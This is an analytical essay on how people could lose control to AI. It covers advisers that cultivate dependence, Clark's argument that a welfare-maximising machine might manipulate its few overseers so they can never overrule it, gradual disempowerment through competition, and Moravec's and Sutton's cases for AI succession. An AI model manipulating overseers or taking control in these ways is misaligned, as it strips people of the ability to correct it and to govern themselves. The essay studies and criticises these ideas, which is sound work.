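Before refusing a request, an aligned assistant should consider the chance that its user will switch to a more compliant one. Suppose that insisting on the lesson is worth 20 units if the user stays. If he leaves, he loses both the lesson and the first assistant's good advice on other matters, which is worth 40 units. Insisting does more good than complying only if the chance that he leaves is below one third, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal (20 × 2/3 = 40 × 1/3). If the user is impatient enough that the chance is higher, the assistant would do better to comply and bring the subject up again later.

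People also choose their helpers in calmer moments than when they need help. Someone who hires a strict piano teacher knows the teacher will be annoying. A demanding assistant could keep its customers if people chose assistants the same way and found it a nuisance to change them. But if people could switch with one tap in the middle of a task, their momentary preferences would decide which assistants stayed in use.

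So a single well-designed machine can't protect people who are free to replace it. The protection has to come from most of the machines on offer, or from a shared system that serves everyone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) explains that when a machine serves many people with different goals, impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and people may have reason to mislead it about what they want. Someone who wants the system to do everything, for example, could exaggerate how much she hates learning. The paper studies a case in which people reveal their preferences through choices that affect their own rewards, so that lying reduces those rewards. This weakens the incentive to mislead but doesn't necessarily remove it.

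### Advisers that gain influence

Two theory papers from 2026 explain how people could lose control even if a machine is not hostile and only gives advice they can ignore.

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models a person who sometimes follows an adviser and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's messages can make the person rely on it more, and this reliance may fade when the messages stop encouraging it. Oberman proves that greater reliance can reduce, and never increases, what the person can guarantee regardless of what the adviser says. Oberman also shows that an adviser rewarded for approval will build reliance if it looks far enough ahead, because people who depend on it rate its answers more highly. In one numerical example, the adviser's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions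 of fifteen.

The proof that reliance weakens people's guarantees assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone. The model also assumes that people either obey advice or ignore it. Oberman leaves out that people can use advice to make a better plan of their own, which is how good advice makes them more capable. He also leaves out changes in what people want and the decay of unused skills, which could make matters worse.

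A defender of aligned machines can reply that Oberman's scheming adviser makes people dependent because it has the wrong objective, which is to win approval. An adviser that served people's considered preferences would not have that reason. The result about guarantees is harder to dismiss because it also applies to benevolent advisers. It measures what a person could secure if the adviser gave the worst possible advice, so someone who relies on a perfectly kind adviser has still lost some power. Political philosophers have long debated whether that loss matters if the adviser stays kind. Oberman sides with the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person never harms them.

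Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a machine with a good objective, human welfare. This objective gives it no reason to get rid of people, but it may still have a reason to make sure that they never overrule it. Only a few people, perhaps some engineers and regulators, can overrule it, and their welfare is a small part of the total. Manipulating them would therefore barely reduce total welfare, and the machine could then pursue its goal without interruption.

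Clark's argument depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the machine regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, even for its own mistakes. It also assumes that the machine adds up welfare across the population, and that manipulating the overseers harms only the overseers. The argument fails if autonomy is a constraint that the machine may not violate, or if everyone's welfare includes living under a system that people can still overrule. It also doesn't apply to a machine that is unsure of its goal and trusts people's judgement, which is the kind Russell wants to build.

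These exceptions mostly support the hopeful view, since a machine that had learned everything people care about would have learned that they want to stay in charge. Clark doubts that training would produce such a machine. Developers train systems on the parts of welfare they can measure, and people's ability to overrule their machines is much harder to measure than their health or reported happiness.

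## The view that competition would push people aside

An AI system can serve its user perfectly and still help make that user irrelevant. Suppose a company's owners like their staff and want to keep them, but a rival run entirely by AI charges half as much. The owners must either replace their staff with AI too or go out of business, and an honest AI adviser will tell them so. Either way, the staff lose their jobs even though they are still willing and able to do them.

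Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and their colleagues built a theory on cases like this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. They add that AI could end this dependence even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that Western governments have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because they needed them.

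### The economy, the state and culture

Most people's economic influence comes from their work. Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because she earns no legal fees while she types. Duvenaud accepts the principle but expects it to fail in practice, because employing people is a nuisance. Companies wouldn't want 12-year-olds in the office even at a dollar an hour, and adults could come to seem just as unreliable. Machines might also do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. Employers' goodwill wouldn't help much, because once machines perform surgery more safely than people, a hospital that keeps its human surgeons puts patients at risk.

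States need people's taxes, work and military service. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on robots for defence could manage without either group. Duvenaud's closest present-day comparison is Saudi Arabia, where most of the government's wealth comes from oil and citizens have little political power. He also expects that people living on a state income would have every reason to campaign full-time for a bigger one, so officials might come to see them as a source of trouble. Politicians would promise to keep humans in charge, but they could not slow automation without falling behind other countries.

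The argument about culture is less familiar. In the past, a group whose customs harmed it tended to die out or copy its neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex. Wealth has already weakened this pressure, and AI could weaken it further by producing most of what people watch and read. AI systems would also talk to one another, so ideas could spread among them without benefiting people. Clickbait is an early, small-scale example. Viewers regret watching it and its makers know it is poor, but anyone who makes something better loses viewers. Giving everyone involved a loyal AI assistant would not remove that incentive.

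Losses in one area make losses in the others harder to reverse. If wages disappear, a government gets its revenue from a few large companies and has more reason to please them. It might then let the companies decide what their chatbots tell people about AI policy. Voters who hear every day that slowing automation is selfish are less likely to demand a share of the profits, which leaves them with even less money to support a party or a newspaper of their own.

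People could be pushed aside without it looking like a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority, but have no real influence. Duvenaud thinks there could be a long and pleasant period of cheap goods and luxury flats. The danger would come later, when the machine economy had grown so much that land or energy became scarce, and a family living on its own acre began to look wasteful. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats this path as the default even if developers solve alignment, and says people would be unlikely to survive it for long. Duvenaud is less certain, and admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share of the income forever.

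### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in the essay "What failure looks like" (2019). Machine learning is good at achieving what people can measure, and the measure often differs from the goal. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes. As machines get better at improving the measured results, institutions drift away from what people care about, and people gradually lose the ability to correct them. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper." The machines in his scenario pursue the wrong targets, so better alignment would help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that something similar could happen even if machines pursued the right ones.

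Critch and Krueger's economic displacement scenario, in which automated companies trade among themselves, is closer to the later theory. It requires only that companies do better without human staff or customers, not that they have a faulty target. Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside put more weight on rivalry in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). An army that waits for a human officer to approve each decision may lose to one that doesn't, and companies face the same pressure in their markets. Each side therefore automates more than it would if it could trust the others to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected people in such a race to lose their jobs and gradually become dependent on AI, which brings their view closer to Russell's.

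### No longer needed and no longer able

Russell worried that people would no longer be able to run their civilisation. If competition alone pushed people aside, they could be as capable as ever but no longer needed. Teaching would help with the problem Russell described, but it would do little for an accountant whose employer knows she is good and has chosen cheaper AI instead.

Being pushed aside and becoming enfeebled could each easily cause the other. Duvenaud expects investors to stop paying for human education once machines offer a better return. A country that no longer employs surgeons will train very few, so the skill will disappear some time after the jobs do. Conversely, a minister who can't follow a draft law written by AI adds nothing by reading it, so leaving her out makes little difference.

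*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) combines the two in a sequence. Institutions find human judgement slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. Delegation weakens people's abilities until they can no longer challenge the decisions, even though they can still vote. The sequence is plausible, but the argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how long each step would take.

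The order of events would help show which cause matters more. If competition is mainly responsible, people should lose authority while they can still do the work, and lose it first where competition is strongest, so trading firms should automate decisions before public libraries do. If reliance is mainly responsible, skills should decline first, even among hobbyists and officials who have no competitors. A bank could test this more directly by retraining its loan officers until they judged borrowers as well as its scoring model. If the bank still let the model decide because it was faster, then lack of skill had not kept the officers from making those decisions.

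Oil states offer a rough historical test of the theory that governments ignore people they don't need, since the citizens of these states aren't obviously less skilled than other people. Saudi Arabia fits the theory. Norway has a great deal of oil and a strong democracy, so public revenue that doesn't depend on citizens' wages is not enough to make a government ignore them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its people's work, which a fully automated economy might not.

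Influence is also difficult to measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong influence), but leaves open how to count influence that only a few people hold. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost any realistic means of recovering their influence. Data on individual users won't solve this problem either, because *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem.

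### Would owners and leaders lose control too?

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that humans would keep power, though it would become concentrated among a small number of them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, they are so easy to copy that competition among them could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax it.

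The same argument applies to politics. A few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers they would foresee the danger, and since they deal with one another repeatedly, they could probably agree to limit their competition. According to the essay, it is implausible that such people would lose power without realizing it. Its rough guess is that, with alignment solved, everyone being disempowered is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

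Kulveit replied that people can legally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how much it collects or how the money is used. Another commenter objected that kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs accepted the arrangement. Duvenaud's comparison with the English aristocracy avoids this problem. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution without anyone having to depose them. That wealth went to other people, though, so the example shows how owners can fall behind but doesn't show machines ending up in charge.

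Ordinary investors could fall behind for similar reasons. At the time of Duvenaud's interview, they had no direct way to buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, which were still private companies. One of the essay's defenders answered that such rules hold back AI systems at least as much as people, so they favour rich investors over poor ones. That seems right, but poor investors could still fall behind. In an economy with no jobs, a single theft or bad law could ruin people for good, because they couldn't work to rebuild their savings.

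How far competition would push people aside depends a good deal on whether keeping them in charge is a one-time cost or a yearly one. Suppose two companies are equally rich, and one spends 5% of its wealth making sure that its AI systems answer to its owners. If it then grows as fast as its rival, it will keep about 49% of their combined wealth indefinitely. But if human involvement instead cuts its growth from 30% a year to 25%, while its rival still grows at 30%, its share falls to about 31% after 20 years and 12% after 50. The essay's argument works only if the cost is close to the first kind. This is believable if owners leave every business decision to AI and only choose how to spend the profits. But such owners would understand very little of what they owned, which is the position that Duvenaud considers vulnerable.

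Kulveit also questions whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, and he expects citizens and officials to resist that. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it decided. The essay asks why those officials wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. Another of the theory's co-authors answered that some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Rivals would then feel pressure to make the same bargain.

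The essay and Kulveit also disagree about culture. The essay predicts that people will copy those who are visibly flourishing, so habits that make people miserable should lose status. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want. He gives the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though some are run by people with almost no money. The essay considers a similar objection, in which companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and honest answers make the companies look bad. Eventually, even the companies' own executives hear no warnings. The essay calls this scenario coherent but unlikely, since staff would still want accurate answers for their own work.

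The criticisms are strongest against the claim that every human being would lose power. They give much less reason to think that the majority, who own little capital and hold no office, would keep any. Rule by a human elite would be better for these people in one respect than rule by indifferent machines, because an elite can feel shame or fear a revolt. But the majority might have no more say in how their society runs.

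### A representative for everyone

One proposal would give each person an AI representative that advises them and looks after their interests. In *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that this would mostly solve the problem if the representatives were aligned and helped people use the power they already have. Shareholders could find out which policies would make them lose control, and voters could learn what a bill would do before it passed.

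Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that representatives would help but points out that companies and states would have them too. In his made-up example, individuals hold 60% of the agency in the world, and companies and states hold 20% each. If AI doubles what individuals can do but makes companies and states five times as effective, everyone is more capable than before, but the individuals' share drops to 37.5%.

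Companies may gain more from AI than citizens do. A company now has to rely on people to do its thinking, so a clever person who sues it is up against other people. Those employees are also badly suited to the company's purposes, since information gets lost between departments and staff have aims of their own. Copies of a single AI could share all their information and work towards one goal, while AIs representing a million citizens would still have a million different clients to satisfy. Kulveit therefore thinks people also need a state committed to keeping them powerful.

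Some replies to Kulveit are hopeful. One commenter proposed a government-run parliament in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI delegate, and another suggested that AI representatives could negotiate with each other far better than people do. But critics of Greenblatt's proposal asked how such a system would survive long enough to be useful, since powerful groups would want to control it. They also asked what a representative could do for a labourer who has nothing left to bargain with, since even good advice would not strengthen his position.

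Duvenaud calls aligned AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. He still doubts they will be enough, because governments might allow civilians only restricted versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest. And people can fail to cooperate even when everyone understands the danger, as when countries see a war coming and prepare for it in ways that make it more likely.

### Whether people would fight back

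All these arguments could underestimate how much people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual change describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might stop the decline. People in these accounts are mostly passive, yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The next people to lose their jobs may be skilled professionals, who are better at organising than most.

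Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, while China's Communist Party can restrict a technology or control what people hear about it. Early choices can set a country's path for a long time, as when an 1846 law set the track width of British railways. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, which could come before the technology. Fear of losing control might lead people to stop the AI development that would have caused that loss.

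This is a fair criticism of any confident forecast, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it. Duvenaud thinks the most likely outcome is a slow loss of influence followed by a sudden seizure of power, because a coup is easier when nobody has to persuade human soldiers to support it.

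*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes the problem's slow pace as an advantage, because people would understand the problem better as it developed and could use AI to help solve it. This helps only if people act while they still have some leverage. The screenwriters could strike because the studios needed their scripts, but a strike by people nobody employs would achieve nothing. Duvenaud describes a race between two trends. People now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly, and AI may make coordination much easier while reducing their influence.

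## The view that handing over control could be acceptable

Some AI developers and writers think people may one day be better off without control over society's decisions, in which case they would have little reason to fight for it. These developers and writers would accept a handover, in which AI takes control of those decisions in a way that is hard or impossible to undo, and a few would welcome it. Others argue only that people could live well after machines had made human effort unnecessary. That claim is easier to defend, and it is compatible with wanting people to govern themselves.

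### Better decisions

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. If self-driving cars caused a fifth as many deaths as human drivers, keeping people at the wheel would mean almost a million more deaths a year. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of handing over some decisions use self-driving cars to make their case. They extend the argument to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They think that once AI demonstrably does these things better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

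A supporter could add that most people would give up very little. One vote among 50 million almost never decides an election, so a citizen who moved from a democracy to a country that machines governed well would lose almost no personal influence and might live ten years longer.

But driving is an unusually easy case, because nearly everyone agrees on what a car should do. A government has to choose between people who want different things. Even if a machine predicted exactly how many jobs a carbon tax would eliminate and how many lives it would save, voters could still disagree about whether to have the tax. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) compares rule by AI to Plato's philosopher-kings and to central economic planning, which were also based on the assumption that whoever knows more governs better. It objects that the ability to detect errors is different from the right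 to decide which errors matter. It adds that the people governed could not audit the machine's judgements, so only its developers and operators could correct it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve the auditing problem, but they wouldn't give a machine the right to decide which errors matter.

Governments already rely on experts they can't fully check. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that the US Congress would have to rebuild itself entirely to do the work of the federal agencies, and would then no longer be a representative legislature. AI might govern better than human agencies do, because researchers may learn more about an AI system's reasons for acting than anyone can learn about an official's. This is a good argument for delegation but not for handover, because Congress can take back an agency's powers by repealing the law that grants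 them.

### Machines as successors

Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton go further, making their case without appealing to what people would gain. Moravec, a roboticist, called future machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out once they can no longer contribute. Parents don't usually think it a tragedy when their children outdo them, and Moravec saw no reason to feel differently about machines.

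In a 2023 talk, Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, urged people to prepare for AI succession rather than resist it. He explained his reasons more fully in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to acquire resources and power over time. He concluded that succession is inevitable and suggested that people could take pride in it.

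Even if each step of Sutton's argument is right, it shows only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. People can't avoid dying either, but they still spend a great deal to postpone it. The case for welcoming the machines depends on comparing them to children, and on whether they would have lives worth living. If they felt nothing, a universe full of them might contain no happiness. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to found the study of existential risk, compared such a future to a Disneyland without children in *Superintelligence* (2014).

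Human parents also don't normally have to step aside before they are ready. Someone could agree with Moravec that machines deserve a future of their own and still think people should keep control of humanity's future.

### Living well without being needed

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a future in which all the usual problems, including AI safety and bad government, have been solved. He distinguishes two ways people might become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people fill their time with activities such as sport, study and bringing up children. In deep redundancy, those activities also lose their practical point. A pill gives the same fitness as an hour in the gym, a brain implant teaches Greek overnight, and a robot is better at calming a crying baby.

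Bostrom doesn't think that deep redundancy would make life worthless. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and have richer experiences of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake or set themselves artificial goals. Some practical purposes might also survive because they involve other people. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a recording by a better singer can't replace him. Bostrom's answer overlaps with Yudkowsky's fun theory, though Bostrom is more willing to let the pressure to rely on one's own strength disappear.

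In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Galway, argues that paid work is bad for most people and that they should be glad to lose it. But he worries that machines will also cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If AI discovers all the medicines, for example, nobody can have the satisfaction of discovering one. Danaher considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to keep up, or give up trying to run the world and put their energy into games and other pursuits whose stakes they set themselves. He prefers the second, which he calls the Virtual Utopia, partly because merging with machines would prolong the competition that makes work unpleasant.

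Bostrom and Danaher describe how people might live if they were no longer useful, but neither shows that AI should govern. In principle, a society could vote to adopt that way of life and vote again ten years later to stop.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels come closer to depicting a handover. Superintelligent Minds run the habitats and spaceships, and the human citizens have long lives, no money and hardly any laws. The citizens can leave whenever they like, and they vote on some major questions, such as whether to go to war with the Idirans. Many who opposed that war broke away. *The Player of Games* (1988) shows how this arrangement can affect one person. Gurgeh, a brilliant games player who has grown bored, lets a machine help him cheat and is then blackmailed. He agrees to travel to an empire that chooses its ruler through a vast, complicated game. The Minds are using him to bring the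 empire down without telling him. The empire is monstrous, and Gurgeh is arguably better off for having gone. The Minds leave him free in almost everything he does, but they manipulate him when they badly want something from him.

### Whether games would be enough

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known argument that games could replace work. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there by hand, because the rules make the game possible. Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need. One of its inhabitants, William Seeker, wants to do science, although every discovery is already in the records. He can choose to try to work out an answer himself instead of looking it up, which makes his research a game but leaves it just as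 difficult as before.

Chess offers some support for Suits. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but people kept playing in enormous numbers. They study the machines' games to improve their own. So people can stay highly competent at something that machines do better, as long as they enjoy it and other people care about the result.

Suits had a doubt of his own, voiced by his Grasshopper, who fears that most people would find life worthless if they learned they had only been playing. William Seeker may care that nobody needs his discovery. Russell's complaint that comfortable people's hobbies are "purely selfish" is a version of the same worry.

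The philosopher Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement helps to explain what games would preserve. In *Achievement* (2015), she argues that an achievement has two parts, a difficult process and a product that the process competently brings about. The product needn't be valuable. A climber who reaches a summit on foot has achieved something that a passenger who arrives by helicopter hasn't. But some achievements also have valuable products. The campaign that eradicated smallpox was difficult, and it spared millions of people from the disease. Games can supply as much difficulty as anyone wants, but they can't easily supply benefits of that kind, and few people would want to bring smallpox back so that someone could eradicate it again.

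Games might replace work, but self-government needs a justification other than the pleasure of doing something difficult, because governing affects other people. A golfer who refuses to carry the ball to the hole harms nobody. But if a health minister rejected a machine's better plan for an epidemic because she found it more satisfying to write her own, she would be letting other people die for her own satisfaction.

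### Machines that live our lives for us

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an imaginary machine that gives people any experience they like. Someone who plugs in floats in a tank and believes they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we are.

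Defenders of *Deep Utopia* and the Virtual Utopia have a good answer to the objection that such a life would be an illusion. A woman who plays chess against her neighbour is playing a real game with a real person, and she really wins or loses.

People's reluctance to plug in may also be partly a dislike of change. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives inside such a machine, and then asked whether they would want to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half chose to stay. If they had cared above all about contact with reality, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave. A small majority, however, would have given up the life they knew for one they knew nothing about.

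Nozick also imagined a result machine, which produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. This is closer to handing control to AI. The person isn't deceived, since a novel really gets written or hungry people really get fed, but the person hasn't done it. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would be "living … our lives for us". His objection also applies to a whole society. If AI passed exactly the laws that a country's citizens would have passed after careful debate, the citizens would have good laws that they hadn't made themselves.

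### Tocqueville's mild despotism

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French political writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, feared that democracies might produce a new and gentle kind of tyranny. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a government that looks after its citizens' pleasures and manages their main affairs. It tries to keep them in permanent childhood, whereas a parent prepares children for adulthood. It softens their wills more than it breaks them, until the nation is like a flock of timid, hard-working animals with the government as its shepherd.

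The citizens in this picture still hold elections and console themselves that they chose their own guardians, but Tocqueville didn't think elections would save them. He thought people who had given up managing their own affairs would gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves, and he could not see how they would choose good rulers. Russell makes the same argument about machines instead of officials. Tocqueville's argument also weakens the suggestion that people could safely hand over everything except the final vote.

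Tocqueville's prediction is about consequences, so a supporter of handover could reply that wise enough guardians would never need replacing. Other critics say that self-government matters even when it leads to worse decisions. In 1905 Henry Campbell-Bannerman, soon to be British prime minister, said that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves. Most people now take this view of empire. Few would conclude that a colony's people were wrong to want independence, even if historians proved that it would have grown richer under foreign administrators.

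The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing the right answer doesn't entitle a person to give orders. He suggested replying to anyone who claims authority on that basis, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat without having the right to control his diet.

Estlund's reply is weaker when other people's lives are at stake. Societies let surgeons, judges and air traffic controllers give orders largely because these people know what they are doing, but they also answer to someone who can remove them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) proposes six dimensions for judging such authority. It applies them first to existing institutions, where the gap in ability between decision-makers and the people affected is limited, and then to a superintelligence, where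 the gap is enormous. People who wanted a second opinion about a superintelligence, as patients can get about a surgeon, might have only another AI to ask.

### When handover would be an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he divides such risks into four classes, including extinction and what he calls flawed realisation. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest feasible control over nature), but in a way that is dismally flawed and cannot be fixed. One of his examples is a world in which machines that feel nothing have replaced people. Moravec's future would be a flawed realisation if the mind children turned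 out to be unconscious.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilisation that is intact but locked into a form with little or no value. An EA Forum entry on dystopias explains that Ord sorts them by how many of their inhabitants want them. An undesired dystopia is one that almost nobody wants, such as a world in which competition has pushed everyone aside. An enforced dystopia is one that only a few people want, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A desired dystopia is one that most people want. Ord's examples include a world that never recognises some serious injustice, and one that deliberately replaces people with machines without realising that the machines are worth much less.

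A contented, enfeebled population would be living in a desired dystopia only if their world had very little value. If Bostrom is right about how good life could be without effort, people who had handed over control might still have nearly all the value available to them, and what they had lost would not be enough for a catastrophe. But a world could be more pleasant for everyone than the present one and still be a desired dystopia, if it had permanently ruled out far better futures.

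The October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of agency as losing control only if it is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential. Neither dependence on machines nor temporary delegation is enough on its own. People can keep meaningful agency without supervising every decision or understanding every part of a power grid, but they need institutions through which they can challenge important decisions and change the rules that govern AI.

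A country that let AI set its interest rates for thirty years would meet neither part of the test, because it would have given up only one power and could take it back. If it let AI run everything but could end the arrangement by referendum, the loss would be extensive but not permanent. Russell's scenario is harder to classify, because he says the loss of knowledge would be very hard to reverse, which falls short of permanent. The paper holds that even a very low estimated chance of recovery doesn't establish that recovery is impossible. That is logically right, but it means people could be sure they had suffered this kind of catastrophe only when it was too late to do anything about it.

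The paper also acknowledges that the test involves moral judgements about which forms of influence matter. It classifies human extinction as existential because it assumes humanity's prospects would end with it, and notes that anyone who thinks successors could carry those prospects forward would need a different classification. Sutton might well say they could. So the definitions can't settle the argument about handover, because people have to decide what is valuable before applying them.

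### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 AI companies argued publicly about the ethics of handing over control to AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes an earlier remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency, control and voice in the future is "a terrible sales pitch". Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic.

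Mills reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus about superintelligent systems. They believed that humanity would safely hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should, rather than fight to keep it. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so her account of the employees' views is second-hand, and she does not say how many employees hold them.

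She also linked the view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoting his past remarks. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, he said that people would really want to hand decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to people. In an essay that year, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

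Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI."

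He separated AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating tasks would save many lives, but that society might want to limit AI building its own successors and might need to slow some uses down to protect jobs. He also thought that people would often prefer to do things themselves, even if AI could do them better. He defended one of his previous remarks, that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let its existing models be used for such weapons. He didn't discuss his remarks about research or distributing resources. The Straits Times incorrectly reported that he hadn't addressed any of his previous remarks.

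The distinction between tasks and governing resolves much of the apparent conflict. A remark about safety-critical cases, for example, is compatible with wanting elected governments to decide where AI may be used. The distinction works less well for an economy in which AI decides whom to reward, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Enough separate tasks can also add up to governing: if AI drafts a country's laws, forecasts their effects and assesses complaints about them, the country's parliament may have little left to do.

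The rivals' stated positions were closer than the quarrel suggested. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and that Axios stood by its story. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with his criticism of the slogans. All these companies had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public only a week earlier.

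Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) that many people in the industry expect machines to replace humans as the driving force in society because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He adds that some do think it good. Ball himself wants people to stay in charge. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued in a lecture that people's history of building civilisation justifies their continued control of it. The student magazine agreed with his conclusion but complained that he hadn't explained what people would use their control for. That is a fair challenge to anyone who defends human control only on the grounds that it belongs to people.

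### Whether control matters in itself

Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of a *New York Times* essay, asks Americans to imagine a red button. If they press it, China leaps so far ahead that they can barely follow what is happening in science or world politics. In return, they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work. The choice is permanent. Klein argues that AI companies are offering a more extreme version of the same bargain, with AI in China's place.

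Many people would hesitate to hand over control even if doing so made them rich. They might doubt that the riches would last once they had no power to insist on them. Or they might value control in itself and object to living under someone else's direction, however well it went.

The first reason can justify much caution. Suppose that life under human control is worth 100 points a century, a good handover is worth 130 and a bad one 20, and people are choosing for the next ten centuries. If they could never take control back, a handover would be worthwhile only if the chance of a bad result were below about 27%. If they could take it back after a century, a bad result would lose them 80 points instead of 800, and they could accept a risk of up to 79%. People who care only about results therefore have good reason to delegate freely but be very wary of anything irreversible.

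But this caution depends on the risk, which evidence could reduce. Someone who also thinks that self-government is worth more than 30 points a century would refuse even a handover that was certain to go well. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman seem to value it even more highly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this means they would forgo any number of cures to keep that control, and people dying of a curable disease might reasonably disagree.

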